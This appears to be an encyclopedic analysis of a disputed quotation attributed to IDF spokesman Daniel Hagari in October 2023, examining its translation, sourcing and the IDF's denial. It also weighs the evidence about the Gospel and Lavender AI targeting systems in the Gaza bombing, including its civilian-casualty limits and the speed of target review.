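# Daniel Hagari's reported remark that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy"

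## What Hagari was reported to have said in October 2023

In October 2023, a few days into the bombing of the Gaza Strip, several news outlets attributed an English sentence about the bombing to Daniel Hagari, the chief spokesman of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF): "The emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy." The IDF says that Hagari never spoke those words. The reported remark kept circulating and became part of the debate about AI in warfare through +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation of the Gospel, an AI system that recommends targets to Israeli analysts.

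The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel. According to +972 Magazine, more than 840 civilians and 350 soldiers and security personnel were killed, and around 240 people were taken to Gaza. Israel's air force began striking Gaza the same day, and on 9 October the defence minister announced a total blockade of the territory, where about two million people lived. The strikes went on for two years and continued less often after the ceasefire of October 2025. The strikes and the ground war killed at least 72,000 Palestinians.

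Hagari was a career naval officer who had commanded Shayetet 13, the navy's commando unit. He took over the IDF Spokesperson's Unit in March 2023 and ran it until 2025. In the first days of the war he briefed the public every morning and evening, and his statements counted as the military's own account of its actions. But a spokesman describes policy rather than setting it, so even a perfect recording of the disputed sentence would be only indirect evidence of the bombing policy.

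### How the sentence spread

On Tuesday 10 October, Common Dreams (2023), a progressive American news site, printed the sentence and credited Haaretz, an Israeli daily that publishes in Hebrew and English. The article dated the remark to that Tuesday and treated it separately from a briefing late on Monday, in which Hagari had talked about the pace of the strikes.

The same day, The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, published a second English version in *IDF to prioritize damage to Hamas over precision strikes in Gaza*. It also credited Haaretz but quoted Hagari as saying that "the emphasis is on destruction, not precision". The Hebrew noun *diyuk* can be translated as "accuracy", "precision" or "exactness", which explains some of the difference. The Insider also publishes in Russian, so the quotation may have been translated through Russian before it reached English. "Destruction"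 is a stronger word than "damage", because a damaged building may still stand. But both versions place the emphasis on damage or destruction rather than on accuracy or precision.

The British Telegraph quoted Hagari's remark in the same words as Common Dreams. According to Modern Diplomacy's *The Telegraph*, a summary of the newspaper's article, the Telegraph took the remark as a warning that Israel had abandoned precision and as an ominous sign for civilians. It also reported an unnamed Israeli official's prediction that Gaza would end up a "city of tents", and quoted Hagari as saying that the top priority of the attacks was to eliminate senior Hamas officials. This second Hagari quotation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the air force no longer cared what it hit, because giving priority to killing particular officials requires identifying them first.

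The source of the quotation became harder to see as other outlets reused it. Truthout's *IDF Official Admits Israel's Goal in Bombing Gaza* (2023), republished from Common Dreams, attributes the quotation only to Hagari near the top and credits Haaretz further down. Seven weeks later, +972 Magazine quoted it without naming a newspaper and dated it to 9 October. Common Dreams, Truthout and The Insider all rely on Haaretz, and none of them prints Hagari's words in Hebrew, so the number of places where the quotation appears is a poor guide to how well attested it is.

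Others objected to the translation before the IDF did. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) preserves a proposed Community Note, a correction that users of the social network X write for one another's posts. The note calls the sentence a mistranslation of what Hagari told military reporters in Hebrew on 10 October about the bombardment of Hamas targets, and it links to a complaint about Haaretz by HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog. One participant rated the note unhelpful on 29 November. A single rating doesn't establish whether the translation was accurate, but its date shows that someone was contesting the translation at least a day before +972 published its investigation and almost four weeks before 25 December, when the IDF (2023) issued a press release denying the quotation and offering its own version as a clarification.

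| Source | English wording | Date of the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams, crediting Haaretz | "The emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy" | 10 October |
| The Insider, crediting Haaretz | "the emphasis is on destruction, not precision" | 10 October, the day Haaretz quoted it |
| The Telegraph, as summarised by Modern Diplomacy | same as Common Dreams | none given |
| +972 Magazine | same as Common Dreams | 9 October |
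| IDF clarification | "focusing on maximum damage" | 10 October |

10 October is the better supported of the two dates. Common Dreams reported the remark that day and distinguished it from Monday's briefing. The IDF rejects the quotation but also dates the briefing it is attributed to to the 10th. +972, writing at the end of November, may have mistakenly placed the remark in Monday evening's briefing, which also contained plenty of harsh language. Anyone checking the quotation against a recording would therefore probably need Tuesday's briefing, not Monday's.

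### The IDF's English texts of 9 and 10 October

The IDF published English texts of Hagari's briefings on its website. The reported remark does not appear in the texts for the evening of 9 October or the morning and evening of 10 October.

In the IDF (2023) text for the evening of 9 October, Hagari says the military's goal is that, once the fighting is over, "every being left in Gaza" should know the consequences of starting a war with Israel. He describes "destructive aerial operations" with thousands of armaments over 24 hours, at five times the pace of Israel's strikes on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in the 2006 war. Sixty aircraft were finishing a concentrated strike in the heart of Gaza as he spoke. He also says that the strikes hit terrorist targets "in accordance with intelligence", and lists terrorist hubs, operation centres, and apartments that terrorists used for operations.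 The line about every being left in Gaza is in some ways more troubling than the disputed sentence, because it refers to the whole population and the IDF published it under its own name. However, it describes the lesson Israel wanted Gaza to draw, and doesn't show how the air force chose or hit its targets.

The IDF (2023) text for the following morning comes closest to the reported remark. Hagari says that the air force has changed its method and now strikes in waves, with tens of aircraft every four hours over the past 36 hours. He then says "We are using every piece of intelligence to maximize damage" and, in the same sentence, lists the targets as meeting spots for terrorists planning to invade Israel, the houses of senior Hamas commanders, operational centres and headquarters, and terrorist infrastructure. A few lines later he says the main strike of the night was on an area, Rimal,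 which he calls "a symbol of luxury" in the centre of Gaza that matters a great deal to Hamas leaders.

By the evening of 10 October the number of air strikes had doubled in 24 hours, according to the IDF (2023) text of that briefing. Hagari reports more than 2,000 pieces of terrorist infrastructure destroyed and names five heavily hit neighbourhoods, where he says hundreds of dead terrorists lie under the rubble. He calls these places densely populated and accuses Hamas of using their residents as human shields. He adds that the air force continues to strike every neighbourhood about which it has "even a chip of intelligence" of terrorist activity. If Hagari meant that literally, the air force needed very little evidence to bomb a neighbourhood. He may also have been boasting of the air force's reach to an Israeli public three days after a massacre.

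The military's Hebrew posts had a similar tone. Airwars (2023), a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, archived one from the afternoon of 9 October. In it, the military reported hitting about 130 targets in three hours and said its aircraft were wreaking "havoc and destruction on Hamas terrorists".

The IDF's own English texts include wording close to the "damage" half of the reported remark, spoken the same day, but nothing close to "not on accuracy." This does not prove that Hagari never said the second half. The three texts are prepared statements, two of them openly addressed to the Israeli public or about the day's events, whereas the IDF places the disputed words in a lengthy briefing for Israeli military correspondents. Something he told those reporters in Hebrew may not have reached the English website. The clarification does not provide the original Hebrew either, since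 it gives Hagari's phrases in English and discusses only one Hebrew word, *diyuk*.

### First reactions

News outlets interpreted the remark differently within the first hours. Common Dreams introduced it as an admission that Israel wanted to inflict severe damage on the territory and was not strictly targeting Hamas installations. The Insider, working from the same Haaretz report, referred in its headline to damage "to Hamas". Both readings are possible because the remark does not specify what was to be damaged.

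The same article in The Insider included remarks by other Israelis that could support either reading of Hagari's. Richard Hecht, the IDF's spokesman for foreign media, told reporters that ministries and the parliament building in Gaza could become targets, saying that a building from which a militant fires rockets is a military target. A former general staff officer, speaking anonymously, said the IDF was trying to inflict as much damage as it could from the air. The officer also said that Israel should hit as many of Hamas's military facilities and decision-making centres as possible, which is a call for more targets and is compatible with hitting each one accurately.

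Critics took the remark as an admission. Yumna Patel, the Palestine news director of the website Mondoweiss, wrote that people in Gaza had been describing indiscriminate bombing and "Now Israel admits the same". The previous day's news explains much of that response, because the remark seemed to confirm what people had already read. Common Dreams cited a New York Times report that strikes had hit four mosques in the Shati refugee camp, and a Middle East Eye report on the market in the Jabalia camp, where Gaza's health ministry said bombs had killed at least 50 people. Some of the people in the Jabalia camp had come from Beit Hanoun after the Israeli army told them to leave their homes. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had spoken on Monday of strikes on health facilities, residential towers and a mosque.

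Hajer Naili, director of communications at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit that works to protect civilians in war, made the legal charge. As Common Dreams quoted her, the statement indicated that Israel was using neither precaution nor proportionality and was not distinguishing civilians from combatants, in violation of international humanitarian law. Her charge names the three basic rules for any attack:

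- **Distinction** requires a force to direct its attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and their property, would be excessive against the military advantage that the attacker anticipates.
- **Precautions** are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller bomb or giving a warning.

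If Hagari did make the remark, it most readily supports the charge about precautions, because a force that ranks accuracy below damage seems to have given up one way of sparing civilians. A violation of distinction is harder to infer, because the remark doesn't name any targets and an air force can bomb very heavily while aiming only at military objectives. Proportionality depends on the civilian harm and military advantage a commander expected from a particular attack, and a general remark about emphasis gives neither. Naili's reading was a reasonable alarm to raise that day, but a finding that Israel broke any of these rules would need facts about particular strikes.

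### Three meanings of "accuracy"

The interpretation of the remark also depends heavily on what a listener takes "accuracy" to mean. In discussions of bombing, the word can refer to at least three things, and in practice a strike can be accurate in one sense but not in another.

One sense of accuracy is *aim*, which means that the bomb lands where the crew pointed it. A guided bomb that hits the intended house and not the one next door is accurate in this sense. Engineers measure this by the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the bombs fall.

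Another is *identification*, meaning that the target really is what the attacker believes it to be. For example, analysts might mark an apartment as a Hamas commander's home when the commander moved out last year and a family with no link to Hamas now lives there. Striking it would be a mistake even if the bomb hit the exact window.

The last sense is *selection*, meaning that the attacker strikes some targets and passes over others. If planners have a list of 500 Hamas sites, they might strike only the 20 rocket stores whose loss would hurt Hamas most in a short operation, but all 500 in a war to destroy the organisation. The second campaign is less "accurate" only because it is less selective, and its bombs may fall just as close to their aim points. The IDF gives *diyuk* this sense, which is why it prefers "exactness" as a translation.

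English-speaking readers will usually think of aim first, because "precision bombing" has meant guided weapons for decades. The Telegraph's notion of precision was broader. According to Modern Diplomacy's summary, it combined precision strikes, telephone warnings and "roof knocking", the Israeli practice of dropping a small explosive on a building to give the people inside time to leave. Warnings and roof knocking are precautions, and an air force could stop using them without its bombs becoming less accurate.

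Accuracy in any of the three senses also does not determine how many civilians die. Hagari's list on the morning of 10 October included the houses of senior Hamas commanders. Even if analysts identify such a house correctly, planners choose it with care, and the bomb hits its centre, the strike can kill the commander's children and neighbours along with him.

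## The critics' case: volume before precision

Critics argue that AI helped the Israeli army bomb more places with less care over each one. Much of their case comes from an investigation that Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published on 30 November 2023 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

Abraham interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including some from military intelligence and the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza. He also used Palestinian testimony, data and documents from the territory, and official Israeli statements. Several of the seven spoke on condition of anonymity, and almost all are unnamed, identified at most by their unit or by past work such as compiling targets. That makes it hard to tell who saw what, and some of the most damaging testimony comes from people describing earlier wars. One official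 who had worked on past operations began his account of the current rules with "To my understanding". But the investigation doesn't depend on the seven alone, because senior commanders had given parts of the same account in interviews and briefings.

### Where the remark stands in the investigation

The reported remark appears in the first headed section of the article, just after Abraham's account of the 7 October attack. He writes that Israeli decision-makers openly promised a response of a completely different magnitude from earlier operations, with the aim of eradicating Hamas. He gives the remark as an example and adds that the army "swiftly translated those declarations into actions". He names the Gospel in his introduction but explains it only three headings after the remark, and he doesn't say that Hagari was speaking of AI. Readers could easily assume that he was, because the article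 is about an AI system.

If "accuracy" means aim, the remark fits the article poorly. Abraham's headline calls the bombing "calculated", and one of his sources says that "Everything is intentional" and that the army knows how much collateral damage to expect in every home. These complaints are about an air force that hits its intended targets. A security source's account of the 2021 war, two years before Hagari's briefing, comes closer to the remark because it describes planners putting damage ahead of accuracy. The source said the army sometimes found something connected with Hamas in a high-rise and could have hit that spot with more accurate weapons, but knocked down the whole tower.

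Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, gave critics a better official quotation than Hagari's, because he was closer to the decisions than a spokesman. According to Abraham, Tishler told military reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, but that the air force had struck entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". His contrast between scale and precision is much the same as the one in Hagari's reported remark.

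### How the Gospel works

Outsiders know little about the inside of the Gospel. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, urged caution for that reason about both its abilities and its role. The testimony describes what people do with the system, in roughly this order:

1. Intelligence data go in. One of Abraham's sources said that the Gospel handles amounts that "tens of thousands of intelligence officers could not process". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, lists satellite images, drone footage, phone tracking, social media and intercepted messages among the data that such platforms need.
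2. Recommended sites come out, in real time. They include the private homes of people whom the army suspects of belonging to Hamas or to Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
3. Someone checks each recommendation. In Utrecht University's short account, intelligence personnel vet the targets. A former intelligence officer told Abraham that a human eye goes over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them".
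4. The target file gives the number of civilians whom a strike is likely to kill. Five sources told Abraham that the army knows this number in advance for private homes and enters it under "collateral damage".
5. Officers compare the number with the limit in force and decide whether they may strike.

RUSI's analysis doubted that any army would let one system take in data in many formats, weigh the reliability of each item, build a target profile and perhaps estimate civilian deaths. If the doubt is right, analysts do more of the work than Abraham's phrase "almost automatically" implies.

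To explain the comparison with the limit, one source described a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", which allows officers to strike every target whose file predicts five or fewer civilian deaths. Suppose the army has files on 100 homes. Forty predict no civilian deaths, 35 predict one to five, and 25 predict more. Under a limit of zero, officers may bomb 40 homes. Under Collateral Damage 5 they may bomb 75, and if the additional 35 strikes kill three civilians each on average, the new limit leads to 105 more civilian deaths. If the Gospel then raises the number of files to 1,000, with the same mix, officers may bomb 750 homes and the expected civilian deaths rise to 1,050, although nobody has changed the limit and the system has made no mistakes.

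The figures in this example are invented, but they show why critics object to speed even when the machine is right. An expert quoted by the NZ Herald similarly said that the army appeared to have accepted a higher rate of civilian casualties, and that this, combined with faster targeting and doubts about accuracy, produced more deaths than people had previously imagined in war.

A general limit also changes how officers judge strikes. The official who had worked on past operations said that in his time the army did not always approve a strike on a home marked Collateral Damage 5, and did so only if it knew a senior Hamas commander lived there. He understood that it could now mark the home of any Hamas military operative, whatever his rank. The older practice resembles what proportionality requires, since it weighs the expected deaths against the importance of a particular target. A single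 limit for all targets omits that weighing unless someone does it separately. The source who described the directive did not say when the army applied it, so the directive illustrates the method but does not show what the limit was in October 2023.

### Fifty targets a year and a hundred a day

Aviv Kochavi, the IDF's chief of staff during the 2021 war, gave the best-known figures on speed. In an interview with the Israeli news site Ynet earlier in 2023, he described the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers that the army set up in 2019 and built around AI. He said its "machine" generated 100 new targets every day during the 2021 war, whereas "there were times in Gaza when we would create 50 targets per year".

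He was proud of this, and so were others. *Algorithmic targeting* (2025), from the Belgian peace research group GRIP, quotes a senior intelligence officer who called AI a "power multiplier" in the 2021 operation. The pace seems to have risen further in 2023. Al-Monitor's *Gaza civilian deaths test Israel's AI precision claims* (2024) cites a military blog entry for the claim that the targeting directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 440 a day.

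Kochavi's comparison overstates what AI alone achieved. He compared slow periods in the past with days of open war, when fighters reveal new targets by firing rockets and moving about. The army had also assigned hundreds of people to the problem. His figures don't prove that anyone rushed, either. If the division had only 200 people and all of them examined targets, 100 targets a day would leave two working days of one person's time for each target. At 440 a day, the same staff would have a little under half a day for each. Not everyone in the unit would have been checking targets, so the real time was probably shorter, but the daily totals aren't enough to calculate it.

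The evidence for haste therefore has to come from people who did the work. One of Abraham's sources, who had served in the division, said its staff prepared targets automatically and followed a checklist. "It really is like a factory," the source said, with "no time to delve deep into the target". The source also said the staff felt judged by how many targets they generated. Although this is one person's account of one unit, it is more telling than Kochavi's numbers because it describes an incentive to approve doubtful targets.

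### "Quantity and not on quality"

The phrase critics most often need also appears in Abraham's investigation, but it comes from a former intelligence officer, not Hagari. The officer told Abraham that with the Gospel the "emphasis is on quantity and not on quality", and described the result as a "mass assassination factory".

The former officer's phrase is easy to confuse with Hagari's reported remark. Both place the emphasis on one thing and not on another, both criticise or seem to admit a lack of care, and both appear in the same long article. Common Dreams' *Israel's AI-Aided Bomb Targeting Creates Massacre 'Factory' in Gaza*, published the day after Abraham's investigation, prints the two a few paragraphs apart under a headline about AI. A hurried reader could conclude that Israel's chief spokesman had described an AI system as careless. The article does mix up some of its speakers,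 attributing Kochavi's figures of 50 and 100 targets to an unnamed source and then giving that source the words about the factory. The former officer's phrase also circulates in campaign material, such as *Everything is intentional* from the BDS Movement, which campaigns for a boycott of Israel.

The confusion matters because the two quotations have different weaknesses. Hagari was a named official, but the IDF denies the wording, and the sentence as reported doesn't mention AI. The former officer was certainly talking about the Gospel but is anonymous, and readers can't tell when the officer last saw the system in use. Joining the two produces a quotation that neither person gave, in which a named official admits that AI targeting is careless. It also means that showing Hagari was misquoted can be mistaken for an answer to the former officer's claim.

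"Quality" is about as ambiguous as "accuracy". A low-quality target might be one based on poor intelligence, such as the home of a man with no link to Hamas, or it might be the correctly identified home of a junior member whose death would make little difference to the war. Abraham's surrounding sentences support both readings, since he moves from the brief human check to the army's estimate of 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, all of them potential targets. Better checking would reduce the first kind of target, which is a mistake, but not the second, which is a result of policy.

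### The argument in premises

Put together, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Israel's commanders wanted to cause maximum damage in Gaza.
2. To keep up such a campaign, the air force needed far more targets than analysts could prepare by older methods.
3. The Gospel supplied targets faster than people could properly examine them.
4. So AI served the volume of the bombing, and precision came second.

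The reported remark can support only the claim about what commanders wanted, because it contains nothing about a shortage of targets or how anyone checked them. Critics have other evidence for that claim. Hagari spoke of using intelligence "to maximize damage" in a text that the IDF itself published on 10 October, and Tishler described attacks on whole neighbourhoods. One of Abraham's sources said that a senior intelligence officer told his officers after 7 October to "kill as many Hamas operatives as possible", and that the army significantly relaxed its criteria for harming civilians. Critics could therefore still start their argument from what commanders wanted, even if Hagari never spoke the disputed sentence.

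Intelligence officers who served in earlier operations described a shortage of targets to Abraham. They said that the air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, ran out of those with military value after ten days in 2021 and after three weeks in 2014. Such a shortage would matter even to an air force bent on damage if it needed a military reason for each strike. Another source said that it did, and that the army would "never just hit a high-rise" without something in it that it could define as military. If commanders wanted widespread destruction under that rule, they needed a great many military reasons, and a system that found them quickly would be very useful. This is the most persuasive step in the critics' reasoning. It also supports the army on one point, since on this account the army kept its rule that every target must have a military connection, however thin.

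The claim about examination rests mainly on the checklist testimony and on the former officer's remark about the brief human check. Another of Abraham's sources described officers giving up accuracy to save time. In some cases, the source said, the army relied on a phone that placed the target only within a wide area, because a more accurate location would have taken "a little more work", and its shelling killed civilians. An English reader would expect this kind of failure, of aim or identification, from the reported remark, but the source did not say that the Gospel had produced those locations. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) quotes another expert, who warned that AI algorithms have high error rates in tasks that demand accuracy and safety, which would make hurried checks more dangerous. The warning concerned AI in general, and nobody has published an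 error rate for the Gospel.

Abraham's evidence about damage is also mostly separate from his evidence about AI. His sources talk about destruction for its own sake chiefly when they describe power targets, the towers and public buildings that the army struck partly to put pressure on civilians. When they describe the Gospel, they talk mostly about the homes of individual militants. One source did connect the two, describing the drive to automate target generation as a realisation of the Dahiya doctrine, an Israeli strategy from the 2006 Lebanon war that calls for overwhelming force against civilian and government infrastructure. But Abraham does not show that the Gospel selected the towers.

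The conclusion can still be right without that link, because bombing thousands of homes is already a high volume of strikes. But a fast system can also be precise. It could produce 100 correct targets a day, and the army maintains that its tools make targeting more accurate. Critics need to show that officers skipped checks they would otherwise have made, or struck people they would otherwise have left alone. The testimony about junior operatives' homes is better evidence that the army struck more people than that it made more mistakes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written nearly nine months into the war, agreed with the critics on the main point, concluding that the army's use of AI had been "more about speed than accuracy".

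### Who has used the remark, and for what

Suchman ties the remark to AI most directly. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, she calls it an "admission" and argues that it must trouble anyone who has promoted data-driven targeting as a more precise and therefore more moral way to fight. She thinks the bombing of Gaza changed the case for AI targeting from greater precision to faster destruction, because a campaign on this scale needs an unbroken supply of targets, which the Gospel helps to provide. The remark was about the bombing, and applying it to the system behind the bombing is her own inference, though a fair one. She wrote after the International Court of Justice opened its genocide hearings on 11 January 2024, more than two weeks after the IDF's clarification, and she doesn't mention the denial.

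She had made much the same argument without relying on the remark. In December 2023 she told OPB that the attack seemed "aimed at maximum devastation", and asked how anyone could explain that if the Gospel worked as the military claimed. One answer, as the Collateral Damage 5 example suggests, is that permissive limits could cause enormous loss of life even if the system identified every target correctly.

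Others have used the remark as evidence about the bombing or the intent behind it. Patel and Naili did so in October 2023, before the Gospel was part of the discussion. Common Dreams did so in December, despite its headline, by placing the remark after a sentence about Israeli officials whose language was sometimes "rife with genocidal intent". The remark is weak support for that charge, because genocide requires an intent to destroy a people, in whole or in part, and the emphasis on damage could refer to damage to Hamas alone.

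A UN commission of inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the bombing from different statements. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2024), citing a Hebrew recording, quotes the Israeli military's spokesman as saying on 10 October that the attacks were unlike earlier rounds and "the number of targets of the past", and that "where there is an inkling of intelligence we attack". The "inkling" remark closely resembles the line about "even a chip of intelligence" in the IDF's own English text from that evening. The commission read the spokesman's words together with the defence minister's statement that he had "released all restraints", and inferred a blanket authorisation to target civilian locations widely and indiscriminately. UN News (2024) reported the commission's broader finding that Israel had chosen its strategy with intent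 to cause "maximum damage".

Two general statements are weak evidence of a blanket authorisation, though the commission also investigated individual attacks and in many cases could not identify a military target. The spokesman's words are more useful than the reported remark for the argument about AI, because they link the new approach to the number of targets. But the commission used them to argue that the bombing was indiscriminate and didn't connect them with the Gospel.

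More recent critics have written more about the systems themselves. GRIP compares the pace of strikes in 2021 and 2023 to show what algorithmic targeting made possible. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) draws on a June 2025 report by the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories, who wrote that Israel's military had developed the Gospel and other AI systems to process data and "generate lists of targets". The comparison and the Rapporteur's finding are evidence, independent of Hagari's remark, that the army used AI to find targets on a large scale, but they don't show how carefully its officers examined each one.

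## The Israeli case: a misquotation, and targets chosen by people

In its December 2023 clarification, the IDF answered its critics by denying that Hagari had made the reported remark. In statements since April 2024, it has also responded that people, not AI, decide what the air force strikes.

### The clarification, claim by claim

The IDF first disputes the wording, saying that Hagari did not speak the sentence "in Hebrew or in English". It points out that he speaks on the record every day and that anyone can check his statements. The denial about Hebrew matters more, because he was briefing Israeli reporters and any English version would be a translation. The IDF is therefore denying that he said anything those English words fairly translate.

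It then gives its own version. On 10 October, it says, Hagari was telling Israeli military correspondents which types of Hamas targets the air force was striking and how many, which munitions it was using, and how it made those choices. The IDF quotes three fragments of what he said and adds explanations in square brackets:

| Words the IDF quotes from Hagari | Meaning the IDF adds in brackets |
|---|---|
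| "balancing accuracy" | accuracy in choosing among Hamas targets |
| "and the scope of damage" | damage to Hamas's armed forces as a whole |
| "focusing on maximum damage" | none |

Without the bracketed words, Hagari said that the IDF was balancing accuracy and the scope of damage, and focusing on maximum damage. The IDF thus accepts that he mentioned both and put the focus on damage. But "balancing" implies that accuracy still mattered, whereas in the reported remark he dismisses it. Hamas appears only in the brackets, so the claim about what Hagari wanted to damage is the IDF's explanation and not part of the quotation.

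The IDF's explanation rests on a change in Israel's war aims. In earlier operations, it says, it wanted only to weaken Hamas and could be selective about which sites to hit. Once the aim was to destroy Hamas's military capabilities, it tried to strike as many Hamas military targets as possible. "Maximum damage" would then mean damage to Hamas's forces and not to Gaza as a whole, and *diyuk* would mean care in choosing among Hamas targets. The IDF therefore calls "exactness" the correct professional translation, although it uses "accuracy" itself when it quotes Hagari.

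The new translation doesn't settle much by itself, since "exactness" could also describe where a bomb lands. The IDF's argument depends on the sentences before and after the disputed one. It says they make the meaning clear, but it doesn't quote them.

The reading is still plausible. In his English text that morning, Hagari followed "maximize damage" with a list of Hamas houses, headquarters and meeting places. The IDF (2025) gave the same account of its war aims thirteen months later, when it answered a New York Times investigation of the first weeks of bombing. It said that earlier rounds were meant to degrade some of Hamas's capabilities, while the wider aims of this war dictated "the scope and pace of the attacks". The IDF didn't mention Hagari in that reply, which makes it less likely that it invented the explanation just to explain away a bad quotation.

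The explanation could be right even if the denial is wrong. Birdwatch Archive has a Community Note from January 2024 that links to the clarification and says Hagari meant that the emphasis was on maximum damage to Hamas "and not on accuracy regarding which specific targets to strike". Whoever wrote the note accepted something close to the reported remark and disputed only its meaning. If Haaretz translated Hagari fairly, this would be a better defence than the denial.

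### Eleven weeks of silence

The IDF issued its clarification 11 weeks after the briefing. HonestReporting had complained about Haaretz's translation by late November, but the IDF does not seem to have objected publicly before 25 December. In the clarification, the IDF did not mention requesting a correction. It blamed "international media outlets" without naming any, although the earliest English reports credited an Israeli newspaper. Hagari does not appear to have discussed the remark in public since he left the post in 2025.

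One innocent explanation for the delay is that the spokesman's office was busy in the first weeks of the war, and the quotation became more damaging once +972 printed it in an investigation of AI targeting. The clarification also came during a series of statements in English about care in bombing. In the IDF's *Compilation of Aborted Strikes Due To Unexpected Presence of Civilians*, published on 19 December 2023, Hagari said that the army chose the right munition for each target "so it doesn't cause unnecessary damage".

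Eight days later, Tischler (2023), in *Statement by the IAF Chief of Staff, Brigadier General Omer Tischler*, called the air campaign "precise, focused, and process-based". Abraham had quoted the same officer, whose name +972 spelled Tishler, as saying that the air force's strikes were not surgical and hit whole neighbourhoods. Both December statements show how the military wanted people to understand the campaign by then, but they are poor evidence of what Hagari told reporters in October.

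### What the IDF says about the Gospel

The clarification doesn't mention AI. The IDF had already advertised its target division's work in early November 2023. In a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a senior official says the division's attacks on sites linked to Hamas are precise and do "great damage to the enemy" but little harm to others. The official claims both precision and damage, which is almost the opposite of the reported remark.

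On 2 November, a senior intelligence official said that AI and hundreds of intelligence staff were finding 90% of the targets in real time and had helped troops destroy 150 tunnel targets on the first day of the ground invasion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023). The newspaper, which had visited the unit that spring, reported that the unit used to find and approve about 10 targets in ten days and now approved about 100.

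The article also gives a reason why speed need not mean carelessness. Previously, analysts were too busy looking for senior commanders to follow up a vague report that a junior militant was near a small "green and orange wall". With better tools they could do both. The extra targets would then come from searches that analysts had not had time to make before, not from skipped checks. The Jerusalem Post adds that the army checks stored targets again before a strike, to confirm that the military object is still there and no civilians have moved in. But if 90% of the targets were new, stored targets were a small part of the campaign.

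From 2024 the IDF emphasised human control more. In April, +972 published an investigation of a second system, Lavender. The magazine's sources said Lavender had identified up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their testimony, officers spent only seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that it had no AI system that identified terrorists or predicted who was one. It said its directives required analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of whether each target met the legal definition.

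The IDF (2024) set out its fullest account in a June statement that it last updated on 19 October 2026. According to that version, the Gospel only suggests physical objects, such as buildings, for an analyst to examine. The analyst reviews the basis for the suggestion and decides whether the object is a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. An operational commander then considers legal, humanitarian and military advice and decides whether to strike, with a separate proportionality assessment for every attack. The IDF says that nobody may rely solely on a suggestion from the Gospel.

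The analyst's check is "independent" only in a limited sense. The analyst examines the sources behind the software's suggestion and consults others "to the extent additional sources are relevant". If someone on an intercepted phone call wrongly says that a family's house contains a weapons store, the Gospel and the analyst could both reach the same wrong conclusion from that call. This kind of check is better at catching the software's bad inferences than at catching bad intelligence.

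The IDF also told the Washington Post, in a statement republished by the NZ Herald, that the tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". This is reasonable in principle, since an analyst who can see all the relevant reports together is less likely to miss the one showing that a commander has moved out. But the IDF gave no error rates from before and after it introduced the tools.

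On accuracy, the IDF told the Guardian that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and that aircraft dropping unguided bombs calculated a release point to keep them precise. In its statements, the IDF concedes that it became less selective about which Hamas targets to hit, but maintains that it still identified them properly and aimed at them accurately.

Some legal writers agree that humans control targeting. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, argues that the Gospel supports human judgement and that commanders make the final decision. It describes the same intelligence procedure as the IDF does, so it is better evidence of the rules than of what officers did under pressure.

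The IDF came closest to discussing that pressure in its January 2025 reply to the New York Times. The newspaper had reported, citing three officers, that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The IDF said it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its rules. But it accepted that in certain phases of the war officers had lacked the time or resources for some methods of estimating civilian harm. It argued that the law requires only what is feasible. It also argued that the law sets no limit on the number or pace of lawful strikes. That is a good answer to anyone who infers illegality from the volume of bombing alone, though it assumes each strike was lawful.

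### *NAZA* and the replies of 2026

The argument about AI resumed in September 2026, when *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, opened at the Venice Film Festival. The title is a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. Abraham also wrote the +972 investigation of the Gospel. The Guardian produced the film, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), and released it online for free on 7 December. Kampmark's admiring opinion article, *The language of extermination* (2026), describes night-time interviews on Tel Aviv rooftops with 24 military and intelligence personnel, whose profiles and voices the filmmakers disguised.

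The film's central charge is that the army used AI to select targets and knowingly accepted very high civilian casualties. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, reports that one interviewee said commanders had approved a strike they expected to kill around 500 civilians, and that the film describes fixed allowances of 20 civilian deaths for a junior Hamas operative and 200 for a senior commander. Kampmark recounts a case in which the army hacked a 12-year-old girl's phone to learn when her father would come home, and then killed her in the strike.

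Press reports on the film and the IDF's replies to it don't mention Hagari's remark, so the remark is unlikely to be an important part of the film. The closest phrase in the coverage is one interviewee's description of the goal as "quantity, not quality", which echoes the former intelligence officer in Abraham's 2023 article rather than Hagari.

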